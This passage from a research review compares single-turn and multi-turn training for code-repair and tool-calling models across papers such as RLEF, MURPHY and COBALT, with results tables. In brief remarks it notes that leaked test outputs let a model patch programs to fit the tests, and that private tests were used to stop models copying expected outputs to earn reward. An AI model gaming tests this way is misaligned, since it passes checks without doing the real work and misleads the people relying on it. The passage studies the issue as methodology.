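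*Beyond Code Pairs* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing test of first answers, using code translation. It covers translation from Fortran, an old language still common in scientific computing, to C++, and from C++ to CUDA, which runs on graphics processors. Two models produced the data in conversation. A "Questioner" read messages from the compiler and from running the code, and asked for the next step. A "Solver" wrote tests for the original program, translated it and repaired the translation until both programs gave the same output.

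The researchers took 3,000 of the resulting records for each language pair and put them in three formats. A code pair contains only the original program and its final translation. A dialogue contains the full conversation, including errors and repairs. A split dialogue makes each exchange in that conversation a separate example, preceded by the conversation up to that point. The researchers then applied SFT to three small models from 2023 and 2024 and tested one translation per program. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed the unit tests.

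| Test and model | Before training | Code pairs | Dialogues | Split dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fortran to C++, 652 programs** | | | | |
| CodeLlama 13B | 42.3 | 68.9 | 74.1 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 73.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 68.1 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 57.4 |
| **Fortran to C++, separate set of 301** | | | | |
| CodeLlama 13B | 12.3 | 26.9 | 23.9 | no result |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25.9 | 24.6 | 23.3 | no result |
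| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.3 | 23.9 | 22.9 | no result |
| **C++ to CUDA, 528 programs** | | | | |
| CodeLlama 13B | 12.5 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.0 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49.2 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| **C++ to CUDA, stricter check, 394** | | | | |
| CodeLlama 13B | 6.6 | 75.9 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.4 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 46.7 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 70.3 |

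Full dialogues beat code pairs in only three of the twelve comparisons, all on the larger Fortran test, where they led by 34 programs for CodeLlama and 80 for Qwen. Code pairs did better in the other nine, sometimes by very little. On the separate Fortran set, which the researchers did not generate with their own pipeline, pairs led by nine programs for CodeLlama and by four and three for the other models. Scores on that set are low because only 116 of its 301 original programs run.

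Training on code pairs also produced more translations that compiled. On the larger Fortran test, 91.6 per cent of CodeLlama's translations compiled after training on pairs, against 88.0 per cent after training on dialogues, and the other two models showed the same pattern. However, the dialogue-trained models wrote more programs that gave the right results on this test. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn correct syntax from pairs and what the program should do from dialogues. This explanation fits the CUDA results less well, because the dialogue-trained models did worse on correctness there too.

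The researchers built the CUDA tests in the same way as the tests where dialogues helped, but dialogues had no advantage over pairs on the CUDA tests. This is evidence against the explanation that dialogues helped because the pipeline that generated them also generated the test programs. Because the benefit appears in only one language and on one test set, it is hard to attribute to the format in general.

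The split dialogues contain the same exchanges as the full dialogues, yet for all three models they were the best format on the main CUDA test and the worst on the larger Fortran test. Chen and colleagues credit the CUDA result to extra updates, since 3,000 dialogues split into 12,770 examples and every model made three passes over its data. But they also describe both training sets as having 3,000 samples, which would remove that advantage. The input limit also differed, at 8,192 tokens for full dialogues and 4,096 for split ones. The way a trajectory is split can therefore affect results as much as whether the training data includes it.

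Training on dialogues helped more consistently once the models could repair their code. Each model received its compilation errors for up to three rounds. The dialogue-trained Qwen rose from 75.3 to 82.2 per cent on the Fortran test, where it finished ahead of the models trained on the other two formats, and from 64.2 to 72.7 per cent on the main CUDA test. Dialogue training had given CodeLlama slightly worse first answers on CUDA than code pairs had, but the dialogue-trained version improved fastest over the rounds. This looks like a real difference in the use of feedback, although repair was not compared with an equal number of fresh attempts. The difference also seems to depend little on messages from running the code, because removing those from the dialogues hardly changed first-attempt scores.

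### Several turns with nothing to repair

A repair dialogue differs from a single answer in that it is laid out as a conversation and its later answers depend on what went wrong earlier. *OpenCodeInterpreter* offers a way to separate the effects of these two differences, although its results date from 2024 and concern a 6.7B model.

Part of the multi-turn dataset Code-Feedback was made by "single-turn packing". This method converts each programming question into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the four most similar questions, and joins two or three of them with the original into one conversation. Each conversation has several turns on related subjects, but no answer depends on an earlier one, and there are no errors to fix. If packed conversations work as well as real repair dialogues, the benefit must come from the conversational layout or the answers themselves. If repair dialogues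 work better, learning to respond to feedback is a plausible reason.

To simulate the repair dialogues, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a first program, ran it, and had GPT-4 respond to the output, for up to three rounds. GPT-4 then played a user complaining about, for example, speed or security, and revised the program again. A smaller set of 500 conversations starts with code that GPT-4 deliberately made faulty. The table shows average scores on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

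| Multi-turn training data | First answer (%) | With execution feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Packed questions (16,600 conversations) | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Simulated interaction (51,000) | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| Both | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Both, plus 500 deliberate errors | 75.2 | 79.1 |
| All of Code-Feedback | 75.1 | 81.9 |

Scores on first answers stayed at about 75 per cent regardless of the training data, but scores with feedback rose by 4.4 points from the top row to the bottom. This suggests that the data changed how well the model repairs its code.

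The individual rows make this weaker evidence for execution feedback. Simulated interaction beat packing by only one point, despite supplying three times as many conversations. The largest gain, 2.8 points, came when the researchers made their last addition, about 500 conversations built from LeetCode, a programming practice site. These conversations group similar problems, or different solutions to the same problem, and contain no failed programs, so they resemble packed questions more than repair dialogues. It would be surprising if so few conversations had such a large effect, and chance probably explains part of the gain.

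Changing the share of single-turn data in the training mixture had an effect of similar size. The full Code-Feedback result, 81.9 per cent, came from a mixture of two parts single-turn data to one part Code-Feedback. Four other mixtures, with one part single-turn data to between one and five parts Code-Feedback, scored between 77.4 and 78.6 per cent with feedback. Without any single-turn data the score was about 76.4 per cent, after correcting what appears to be a swapped pair of numbers in the published table. The full result is therefore the best of six mixtures, and good single-turn examples contributed to it.

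OpenCodeInterpreter gained 6.8 points from execution feedback at test time. DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned version of the same DeepSeek-Coder base gained 6.7 points with no training on Code-Feedback. Magicoder, which other researchers had tuned from that base on single-turn data, lost one point. Training on Code-Feedback may thus have preserved an ability to use feedback that some single-turn training weakens, without improving it beyond what DeepSeek's tuning achieved. All these gains are inflated, because the feedback included inputs and expected outputs from the tests used for scoring, so a model could patch its program to fit them.

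Ordinary conversations make it easier to change the number of turns while keeping the tasks the same. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 conversations with two to eight user turns and no code execution, then made copies cut to at most one, two or four user turns. It added each version to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, by either SFT or DPO.

Their test measures how much a preceding conversation worsens a model's answers. Each test conversation ends with a request that makes sense by itself. GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the conversation does not make answers worse, and lower values mean that it does. IFEval and MMLU are single-turn tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU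 tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Longest added conversation | SFT: win rate | SFT: IFEval | SFT: MMLU | DPO: win rate | DPO: IFEval | DPO: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| One turn | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 | 38.9 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| Two turns | 43.5 | 76.3 | 62.2 | 41.6 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| Four turns | 41.8 | 75.6 | 63.1 | 42.9 | 83.7 | 68.2 |
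| Eight turns | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |

Single-turn data produced most of the improvement. With SFT, the one-turn version produced a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the full conversations. With DPO, the gains were 3.9 and 5.9 points. Single-turn pairs also accounted for most of the multi-turn gain in mathematics with UltraInteract. A second turn added a few more points, but further turns brought no consistent benefit.

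A win rate against the model's own answers can also rise because those answers get worse, so Graf and colleagues also compare against fixed answers from GPT-4. In that comparison, the SFT model's win rate rose from 10.0 to 16.9 per cent with one-turn data and to 20.7 per cent with the full conversations, so the single-turn share of the gain drops to about two thirds. The multi-turn format does seem to contribute something, but comparing only the first and last rows of the table would greatly overestimate its effect.

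The extra turns did not cause the losses after SFT, since scores also fell with the one-turn version. With the full conversations, IFEval fell by 8.5 points and MMLU by 3.5. With the one-turn version, IFEval fell by 8.3 and MMLU by 7.0. Graf and colleagues suspect the quality of the answers, which came from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B. Answer quality matters more under SFT than under DPO, where both scores barely moved.

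### A loss on multi-turn tool calls

In the translation and conversation experiments, multi-turn data did little harm to multi-turn performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where multi-turn data did harm multi-turn performance. The paper studies tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to an outside program, such as a flight search, and then reads the result. The researchers took about 700 single-turn and 700 multi-turn examples from the same two public collections, trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each set, and tested both copies on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

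Before training, the model scored 22.7 per cent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Training on single-turn data lowered this to 20.2 per cent, and training on multi-turn data lowered it to 15.9 per cent. Scores on single-turn tasks, already between 79 and 89 per cent, rose by at most 1.4 points with either dataset. These figures average three test runs, but the researchers trained each model only once.

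Liu and colleagues describe this as a controlled experiment that isolates the format, but their appendix shows that they trained with RL, not SFT, and that the two conditions differed in other ways that matter for RL. They removed every single-turn prompt that the untrained model solved in all eight attempts, but used the multi-turn set as published. The multi-turn set therefore probably contained more prompts that gave GRPO no training signal. The rewards also differed, since a single-turn answer had to put its reasoning and its tool call inside the correct tags, while a multi-turn answer only had to contain the correct call.

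The multi-turn training also never exposed the model to the consequences of its own earlier calls. The researchers split each recorded trajectory into steps. At each step, the model read the recorded history and proposed the next call, and it earned a reward only if that call exactly matched the recorded one. A different but equally valid call earned nothing, and if the recorded trajectory had taken a poor route, the reward favoured following that route.

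Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation: errors accumulate over a trajectory, and a step marked correct can cause problems later. They also point out that the training data had little in common with the test. This mismatch in subject matter may explain why neither set helped, but it does not explain why multi-turn data did more harm, because the two sets were about equally unlike the test. On a measure of text similarity to BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the multi-turn examples scored 0.063 and the single-turn examples 0.065, while the tasks scored 0.132 among themselves.

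Better multi-turn data gave better results. For their main experiments, the researchers used about 2,600 steps from another collection, after removing prompts that a stronger model could not solve in eight attempts. With an improved system prompt, RL on these steps raised the BFCL multi-turn score from 37.2 to 39.4 per cent. RL on a larger sample of 6,000 steps raised the overall score on ACEBench, another test of tool use, from 65.4 to 77.5 per cent. There were no matching runs on single-turn data, so these results show that multi-turn data can help with tool calling, but not that it helps more than single-turn data would.

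The starting score of 37.2 per cent, up from 22.7 for the same untrained model, came entirely from the new system prompt, the standing instructions at the beginning of the input. Several other choices in the test also moved the multi-turn score:

| Choice in the test | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, ten runs | deviations of up to about 3 points |
| History as separate messages, not one block of text | 6 to 8 points higher |
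| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history | about 3 to 5 points higher for Qwen3 4B and 8B |
| Adding four instructions to the system prompt | about 14.5 points higher for Qwen3 4B |

Single-turn scores varied much less with the random seed than multi-turn scores did. In a long interaction, a small early difference can change the model's next actions, and later steps magnify the difference.

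The two trained models differ by 4.3 points on the multi-turn tasks, which is less than the effect of rearranging the history. This does not invalidate the comparison, because Liu and colleagues tested both models under the same conditions. But it makes it risky to compare multi-turn scores across papers, or to trust a gain of a few points if the trained model was tested with a different prompt or template from the baseline.

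A follow-up experiment varied the system prompt. Repeating the default prompt to make it longer barely changed the score (22.9 to 23.6 per cent). Adding two new instructions, to stop once the request has been met and to check each tool's requirements before calling it, raised the score to 36.0 per cent. Adding the other two, one of which was to analyse errors and try again, raised it only another 1.5 points. The untrained model could evidently do many of these tasks already but didn't follow the conventions of the test. Training on trajectories that demonstrate those conventions would produce the same kind of improvement, which could easily be mistaken for better reasoning.

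### Quality, match with the test, or number of tokens

Training on trajectories seems to work best when the test requires the same kind of behaviour. The 3D model learned to render, inspect and edit, and those skills help on BlenderWorld. In code translation, training on full dialogues usually produced worse first attempts than training on code pairs, but better repairs. *OpenCodeInterpreter* found no change in first answers but some improvement with feedback. The main exception is the larger Fortran test, where training on dialogues clearly improved first answers.

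In tool calling, the score fell even though the training examples and the test tasks both had several turns, so matching the number of turns is not enough. The model was trained to predict the next call in a record it had not produced, but in the test it had to continue from the results of its own calls. DeepSeek's trajectories also came from another model, but they were complete, successful attempts of the kind the test required.

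Data quality helps explain this contrast, and the 3D experiment gives the best estimate of how much it matters. Filtered trajectories beat final code by 11.75 points overall, and filtering accounted for 6.27 of those points. Unfiltered trajectories still beat final code by 5.48 points, so quality doesn't explain the whole advantage. In the tool-calling experiment, the researchers filtered only the single-turn set, which may have been enough to reverse the result.

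The number of training tokens is harder to rule out as an explanation. More tokens can't be sufficient on their own, because the unfiltered 3D trajectories contained plenty of text and gave much weaker results, and in Graf and colleagues' experiment, conversations of up to eight turns did no better than the same conversations cut to two. But the experiment that most favoured trajectories also had the largest imbalance in the amount of training. An easy check would have been to repeat the final-code examples until both models had received the same number of updates. A stricter one would have been to add single answers to new tasks until the token counts matched. Without either check, the 11.75 points are best read as the combined effect of trajectories and the much greater amount of training that came with them.

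## Reinforcement learning with one attempt or several

In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained on histories it had not produced. Most multi-turn RL on code instead lets the model run its own program, read the result and try again before it receives a reward. Researchers can then make cleaner comparisons by keeping the problems and the starting model fixed and changing only the number of attempts. The best-known such comparison is in *RLEF* (2024).

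### How RLEF trains a model

Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 12,700 problems from CodeContests. Each problem has a few public tests, often only one, and a larger set of private tests. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a Python program.
2. The program runs on the public tests. If it fails, the model receives the failed input with the expected and actual outputs, or the error message, and writes a new program.
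3. The trajectory ends when a program passes all the public tests, or after the third program.
4. The last program runs on the private tests too, and the result determines the reward.
5. PPO updates the model.

The private tests stop the model from earning a reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its program. They also make the task harder, because if a program passes the public tests but fails a private one, the trajectory ends and the model can't repair the program.

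The reward for answer $a_t$, given everything before it ($s_t$), is

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trajectory ends and all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if the trajectory ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } a_t \text{ contains no valid code} \end{cases}$$

A valid program that fails before the last turn earns nothing. Gehring and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, where $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give the answer. Calling the total $R$, PPO uses the advantage

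$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} R(s_i, a_i) - V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is a second network's prediction of the reward still to come. It makes one prediction per turn, before the model answers, and every token of the answer gets the same advantage. When the researchers predicted a separate value for each token instead, the 8B model's test score was 13.7 per cent rather than 16.0.

Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem within three turns, so that $V = 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. If it writes a faulty program, reads the error and then fixes the program, the faulty program's advantage is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, ignoring the penalty. A correct first program has the same advantage. Correct first programs still do better on average, because the model fails to repair many of the faulty ones, but this gap shrinks as the model gets better at repair.

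### Training and testing with one turn or three

Gehring and colleagues also trained both models with the same method but only one turn, then tested every model with and without feedback. The 1@3 scores below are percentages of problems solved with a budget of three programs per problem. The "no feedback" columns use three independent programs, and the "feedback" columns use one trajectory of up to three turns.

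| Model and training | Test: no feedback | Test: feedback | Validation: no feedback | Validation: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 11.6 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 8B, one turn | 9.9 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 8B, up to three turns | 9.5 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 70B, untrained | 25.9 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| 70B, one turn | 27.3 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| 70B, up to three turns | 30.3 | 40.1 | 25.8 | 37.5 |

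(Two passages in the paper's text give 38.0 instead of 40.1.)

The no-feedback scores roughly indicate how good the first answers are, since three programs sampled at a low temperature tend to be alike. On the test set, multi-turn training slightly lowered the 8B model's no-feedback score and raised the 70B model's. On the validation set, the 8B model improved by 6.8 points and the 70B model hardly changed. The test set has 165 problems and the validation set 117, so these differences amount to three to eight problems. When the two sets are pooled, the no-feedback score rises by 1.6 points for the 8B model (10.7 to 12.3) and 2.7 points for the 70B model (25.8 to 28.4). These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the validation set to choose which version of each model to keep.

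Multi-turn training improved both models' scores with feedback on both the test and validation sets. The pooled score rose from 9.8 to 16.5 per cent for the 8B model and from 26.8 to 39.0 per cent for the 70B model. For the 70B model, most of the gain came from better use of feedback. Before multi-turn training, a trajectory with feedback beat three independent programs by 1.6 points on the test set and 0.3 on the validation set. After it, the leads were 9.8 and 11.7 points. The evidence is weaker for the 8B model, where the lead after training was 6.5 points on the test set but only 1.0 on the validation set.

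The untrained models often resubmitted the same program after an error message, while the trained ones made larger changes and fixed more errors. The trained models fixed errors less reliably when the researchers replaced the real error messages with unrelated ones.

Single-turn training produced 5.4 points of the 70B model's 12.6-point gain with feedback on the test set, and 5.2 of 11.6 points on the validation set. It produced almost none of the 8B model's gain on the test set. Gehring and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had some ability to use feedback, so its better programming carried over to multi-turn tests.

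The comparison does not control for compute. Both 8B runs lasted 12,000 updates, but a multi-turn trajectory can contain three programs, so the multi-turn model may have trained on up to three times as many programs as the single-turn model. Longer single-turn training might have narrowed the gap.

Multi-turn training helps less when the model can generate more programs. With 100 programs generated and ten submitted, it raised the 70B model's test score from 50.3 to 54.5 per cent. Much of the 12.6-point gain with three programs therefore came from problems that the untrained model could also solve with more tries.

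### Fine-tuning on successful trajectories

Gehring and colleagues also tried SFT on multi-turn data. The untrained 70B model attempted each training problem 100 times, with feedback and up to three turns, and the researchers kept the 313,639 trajectories that ended in a correct program. They trained on only the final program in each trajectory, which worked slightly better than training on every program.

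Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not raise test scores. With feedback, the 8B model went from 10.5 to 10.0 per cent and the 70B model from 27.5 to 27.2. With RL, they scored 16.0 and 40.1. SFT raised validation scores slightly, to 10.3 and 27.7. Multi-turn trajectories alone are therefore not enough to raise test scores, even when execution has confirmed that each one succeeds.

SFT and RL differed in their training data as well as their algorithm. The SFT trajectories all came from the untrained 70B model, which was poor at using feedback. Only about a quarter of its attempts succeeded, and many of those presumably succeeded with the first program and so contained no repair. In RL, each model trained on its own attempts as it improved, so later trajectories could include repairs that the untrained model would rarely have made. RL also learned from failures and used far more data, about 3.1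 million trajectories for the 8B model and 2 million for the 70B model.

The paper doesn't fine-tune a fresh model on trajectories from the RL-trained 70B model, though doing so would have helped to separate these explanations. If that model had come close to 40 per cent, the quality of the trajectories would explain most of the gap. The paper also has no SFT run on single answers, so it can't show whether the multi-turn format helps or hurts under SFT.

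The trajectories did help models that had not been instruction-tuned. The 70B base model solved 5.8 per cent of test problems with worked examples in the prompt, and 10.9 per cent after SFT. The instruction-tuned models probably already had most of the abilities that training on these trajectories could provide.

### A separate repair model

Another way to use failed programs is to train a second model to fix them. During the single-turn RL run, Gehring and colleagues collected 1.48 million programs that had failed public tests. They paired each with a randomly chosen correct solution to the same problem and fine-tuned an 8B model to produce the correct solution given the failed program. At test time, the single-turn model wrote the first program and the repair model had up to two attempts to fix it.

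Together they solved 12.6 per cent of the test problems, compared with 10.9 per cent for the single-turn model using feedback on its own and 16.0 per cent for the RLEF model. On the validation problems, the scores were 14.8, 10.2 and 17.2 per cent respectively. Adding a specialist helped, but less than training one model to do both jobs. The training pairs may explain part of the difference, because a random correct solution often uses a different approach, which teaches the model to replace a program more than to find its error.

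### Transfer to easier benchmarks

To see whether the gains carried over, the researchers tested the RLEF models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the two sets of short Python problems. The models received feedback from the original tests and were scored on the added ones. The budget was again three programs per problem.

| Model | HumanEval+: no feedback | HumanEval+: feedback | MBPP+: no feedback | MBPP+: feedback |
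|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 65.3 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| 8B, RLEF | 67.5 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| 70B, untrained | 73.2 | 75.0 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| 70B, RLEF | 78.6 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

All four scores with feedback rose, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The 8B model improved mainly because it used feedback better. The 70B model gained 5.4 points on HumanEval+ both with and without feedback, so training improved the programs it wrote from the task alone but did not change how much feedback added. The skill in using feedback that the models learned from RLEF on competition problems therefore carried over only partly.

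### MURPHY and credit for failed attempts

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, which is harder over several turns because no two attempts have the same history after the first turn. *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by building a tree of attempts. The model writes eight programs for a problem. For each one that fails, it gets a new prompt containing the problem, the failed program and the execution feedback, and writes eight repairs. This gives up to 72 programs per problem, and GRPO compares each only with the others written from the same prompt.

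A program's own reward $r(v)$ is the share of tests it passes. Before making the comparisons, the method raises a failed program's reward to that of its best repair:

$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big)$$

where $C(v)$ is the set of repairs of program $v$. Suppose two first programs each pass 20 per cent of the tests, and one of them leads to a perfect repair. That program now counts as 1 and the other stays at 0.2 if none of its repairs does better. GRPO then makes the first more likely, even though both were equally wrong. As in RLEF, a failed program with a successful repair earns as much as a correct one.

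The workshop version of the paper is more useful here because it includes single-turn GRPO with the same maximum of 72 programs per problem. It also includes plain multi-turn GRPO, in which the model writes 72 first programs and repairs each failure once. All the models trained on 1,000 problems. During evaluation, each model had up to three attempts at a problem and stopped once its program passed the visible tests.

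| Model and training | HumanEval: first answer | HumanEval: three attempts | MBPP: first answer | MBPP: three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | 74.2 | 80.1 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| Single-turn GRPO | 77.4 | 82.1 | 45.9 | 57.2 |
| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 70.3 | 82.1 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| MURPHY | 79.7 | 86.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, untrained | 37.2 | 46.0 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| Single-turn GRPO | 41.3 | 43.7 | 32.9 | 35.8 |
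| Plain multi-turn GRPO | 39.0 | 41.9 | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| MURPHY | 45.5 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 39.7 |

Adding turns and execution feedback to GRPO did not clearly improve results by itself, even though plain multi-turn GRPO could generate twice as many programs as single-turn GRPO. On the four scores that allowed three attempts, it tied single-turn GRPO on one, beat it on one by 1.3 points and trailed it on two by about 2 points each. MURPHY beat single-turn GRPO on all four, by 3.9 to 8.5 points. Its first answers were better than single-turn GRPO's on HumanEval but worse on MBPP.

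The repair rate, which is the share of first failures that later attempts fixed, net of any correct programs they broke, shows where this lead came from. For Qwen3 1.7B, MURPHY raised the rate from 23 to 34 per cent on HumanEval and from 19 to 31 per cent on MBPP. OLMo's rate was about the same before and after MURPHY, between 12 and 15 per cent on both benchmarks, but single-turn GRPO cut it to about 4 per cent. MURPHY therefore helped OLMo mostly by improving its first answers while preserving its existing ability to use feedback. The loss of that ability under single-turn GRPO resembles the loss that MINT found after instruction tuning.

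These results warrant caution because the scores average three test runs of each trained model, which leaves out the variation between training runs. The single-turn GRPO baseline is also unstable, since it sometimes did better with eight programs per problem than with 72. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of harder programming tasks, MURPHY had no advantage for the two models in the table. With Qwen3 1.7B, it scored 20.3 per cent after three attempts, against 20.5 for single-turn GRPO. With OLMo, it scored 3.4 per cent, against 6.3 for single-turn GRPO with eight programs per problem.

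The revised version, *MURPHY* (2025), leaves out BigCodeBench-Hard and single-turn GRPO but adds LiveCodeBench, a benchmark regularly updated with new competition problems. On LiveCodeBench's medium problems, Qwen3 4B trained with MURPHY scored 5.8 points higher than the untrained model on first answers and 5.9 points higher after five attempts. On hard problems, the lead grew from 3.6 to 5.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore appeared in the first answer, although the paper presents these results as gains in self-correction. Plain multi-turn GRPO matched the untrained model on hard problems and scored slightly below it on medium ones.

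The way the method passes rewards back mattered much more for OLMo than for Qwen3 1.7B. OLMo's three-attempt score on HumanEval was 52.2 per cent when the researchers gave a failed program credit for its best repair, and 41.9 per cent when they gave it credit for the average of its repairs. For Qwen3 1.7B the difference was only a point.

The amount of computation required is a problem for every method of this kind. RLEF's 70B run used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours. In *MURPHY*, dropping groups of repairs with similar rewards before each update shortened a training step by 21 per cent and lowered three-attempt scores by less than a point. Extra turns take even longer when each program has to compile and run on a graphics processor, and *LEAP* (2026), a method for training models to write such programs, saves time by limiting extra turns on easy tasks.

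### Training one step at a time

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, avoid generating whole trajectories during RL. They first train a model with single-turn RL and let it attempt each problem 16 times, with up to three turns per attempt. They keep trajectories that contain at least one correct program, drop problems that are too easy, and cut the trajectories into partial histories. In the RL stage that follows, the model reads one of these histories and writes only the next program, which earns the share of hidden tests it passes. The objective is

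$$J_{\text{next}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x_0, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a partial history drawn from the collected trajectories $D$, with every turn equally likely, $x_0$ is the problem at its start, and $y$ is the next program. The histories come from the earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the multi-turn objective takes them from the model in training. The justification is that a bad program does limited damage, because a good enough model can write a correct one in the next turn whatever came before. Chen and colleagues prove that optimizing this objective loses at most $2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}$ in average reward, where $\eta$ limits how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This bound is loose, since with three turns and $\eta = 0.0005$, about the largest average divergence they measured, it allows a loss of 0.25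 on a scale from 0 to 1. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

The researchers tested on 175 problems from LiveCodeBench and 250 held-out problems from TACO, the collection of competition problems they trained on. The scores are the percentages of problems solved after eight rounds of revision.

| Training | R1-Distill 8B: TACO | R1-Distill 8B: LiveCodeBench | Qwen3 8B: TACO | Qwen3 8B: LiveCodeBench |
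|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 22.7 | 47.4 | 32.3 |
| Single-turn RL | 37.7 | 27.7 | 48.7 | 34.7 |
| COBALT | 43.2 | 31.7 | 54.5 | 38.5 |
| Single-turn RL, then COBALT | 46.4 | 31.2 | 56.9 | 37.9 |

COBALT beat single-turn RL by about 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 5.5 to 5.8 on TACO, starting from the same models before any RL. Single-turn RL produced between a fifth and three fifths of COBALT's gain, and its share for the 70B model in RLEF also falls in this range. Problem filtering may account for part of COBALT's lead, and COBALT's histories depend on a model already trained with single-turn RL. Chen and colleagues say their efficiency comparison with online multi-turn RL does not match total compute, because it leaves out the compute used to collect the trajectories.

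They also compare COBALT with scores from *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B with online multi-turn RL. On LiveCodeBench, plain multi-turn GRPO solved 28.4 per cent of problems with the first answer and 30.5 per cent after three revisions, while COBALT rose from 26.8 to 34.9 per cent. This suggests that COBALT's gain comes from revision, but the two papers used different training data.

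*Beyond Binary* proposes a different reward, VeRPO, which gives credit in every turn for the tests a program passes. A simple pass rate mostly rewards easy tests. For 53 per cent of TACO problems, over nine tenths of the tests were easy enough that Qwen3 8B already passed them more than 80 per cent of the time. VeRPO therefore gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. It also multiplies the reward for a correct final program by $\gamma^k$ after $k$ turns, with $\gamma$ normally below 1, so a program that is correct on the first turn earns a larger reward than one repaired later. VeRPO scored 0.7 points higher than plain multi-turn GRPO on first answers and 2.6 points higher after three revisions. *MusaCoder* (2026), on code for graphics processors, also protects first answers by making the first turn the main source of reward.

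Making better use of feedback hurts performance when the feedback is wrong. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests per problem and let the models revise as usual. Over eight rounds, the score of the Qwen3 8B model with both stages of training fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent, as it changed correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests. When the training data also included histories with such errors, the score rose instead, to 50.5 per cent, but results on LiveCodeBench dropped slightly.

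### When the model writes its own tests

All these methods get their feedback from ready-made tests, which often don't exist outside programming competitions. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the tests itself. In each turn, the model writes a program and some test cases, a Python interpreter runs them, and the model reads the results before revising. Training still requires known correct solutions to filter out faulty tests, but at inference the model has only its own tests.

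ReVeal's reward has three parts: the pass rate of the final program, the improvement in pass rate from one turn to the next, and the share of the model's tests that the correct solution passes. Jin and colleagues trained a 32B model with up to three turns and compared it with single-turn RL from the same starting point. When tested in ReVeal's format, the single-turn model solved 33.4 per cent of LiveCodeBench problems with its first program and 33.0 per cent after eight turns, so revising did not help. The ReVeal model improved from 34.8 to 37.7 per cent.

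When only the final program earned a reward, the model trained on multiple turns scored 32.7 per cent on its first answer, about the same as with single-turn RL, and 36.1 per cent after eight turns. Adding both extra rewards raised the first-answer score by 2.1 points, so they seem to have improved first answers too. But part of that gain may be chance, because adding either reward alone lowered the score, to 32.3 or 30.7 per cent.

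An experiment with Qwen3 4B changed only the maximum number of training turns. With one turn, the model writes a program and tests but cannot revise.

| Training | LiveCodeBench: first turn | LiveCodeBench: eight turns | CodeContests: first turn | CodeContests: eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal, one turn | 37.3 | 41.7 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| ReVeal, up to three turns | 40.6 | 44.5 | 28.5 | 33.9 |
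| ReVeal, up to five turns | 38.6 | 44.0 | 28.4 | 33.5 |

Training with three turns instead of one raised the eight-turn scores by about 3 points. All of this gain was already present in the first answer on LiveCodeBench, and more than half of it was on CodeContests. The model trained with one turn gained about 4 points from revising, even though it had not been trained to revise. These results are nearly the opposite of the 70B result in RLEF, where most of the gain came from using feedback. Before this training, Qwen3 4B may already have been better at repairing programs than the 2024 Llama models were, which would leave less for multi-turn training to add. As in RLEF, the runs with more turns also produced more programs per trajectory, so extra training could explain some of the improvement.

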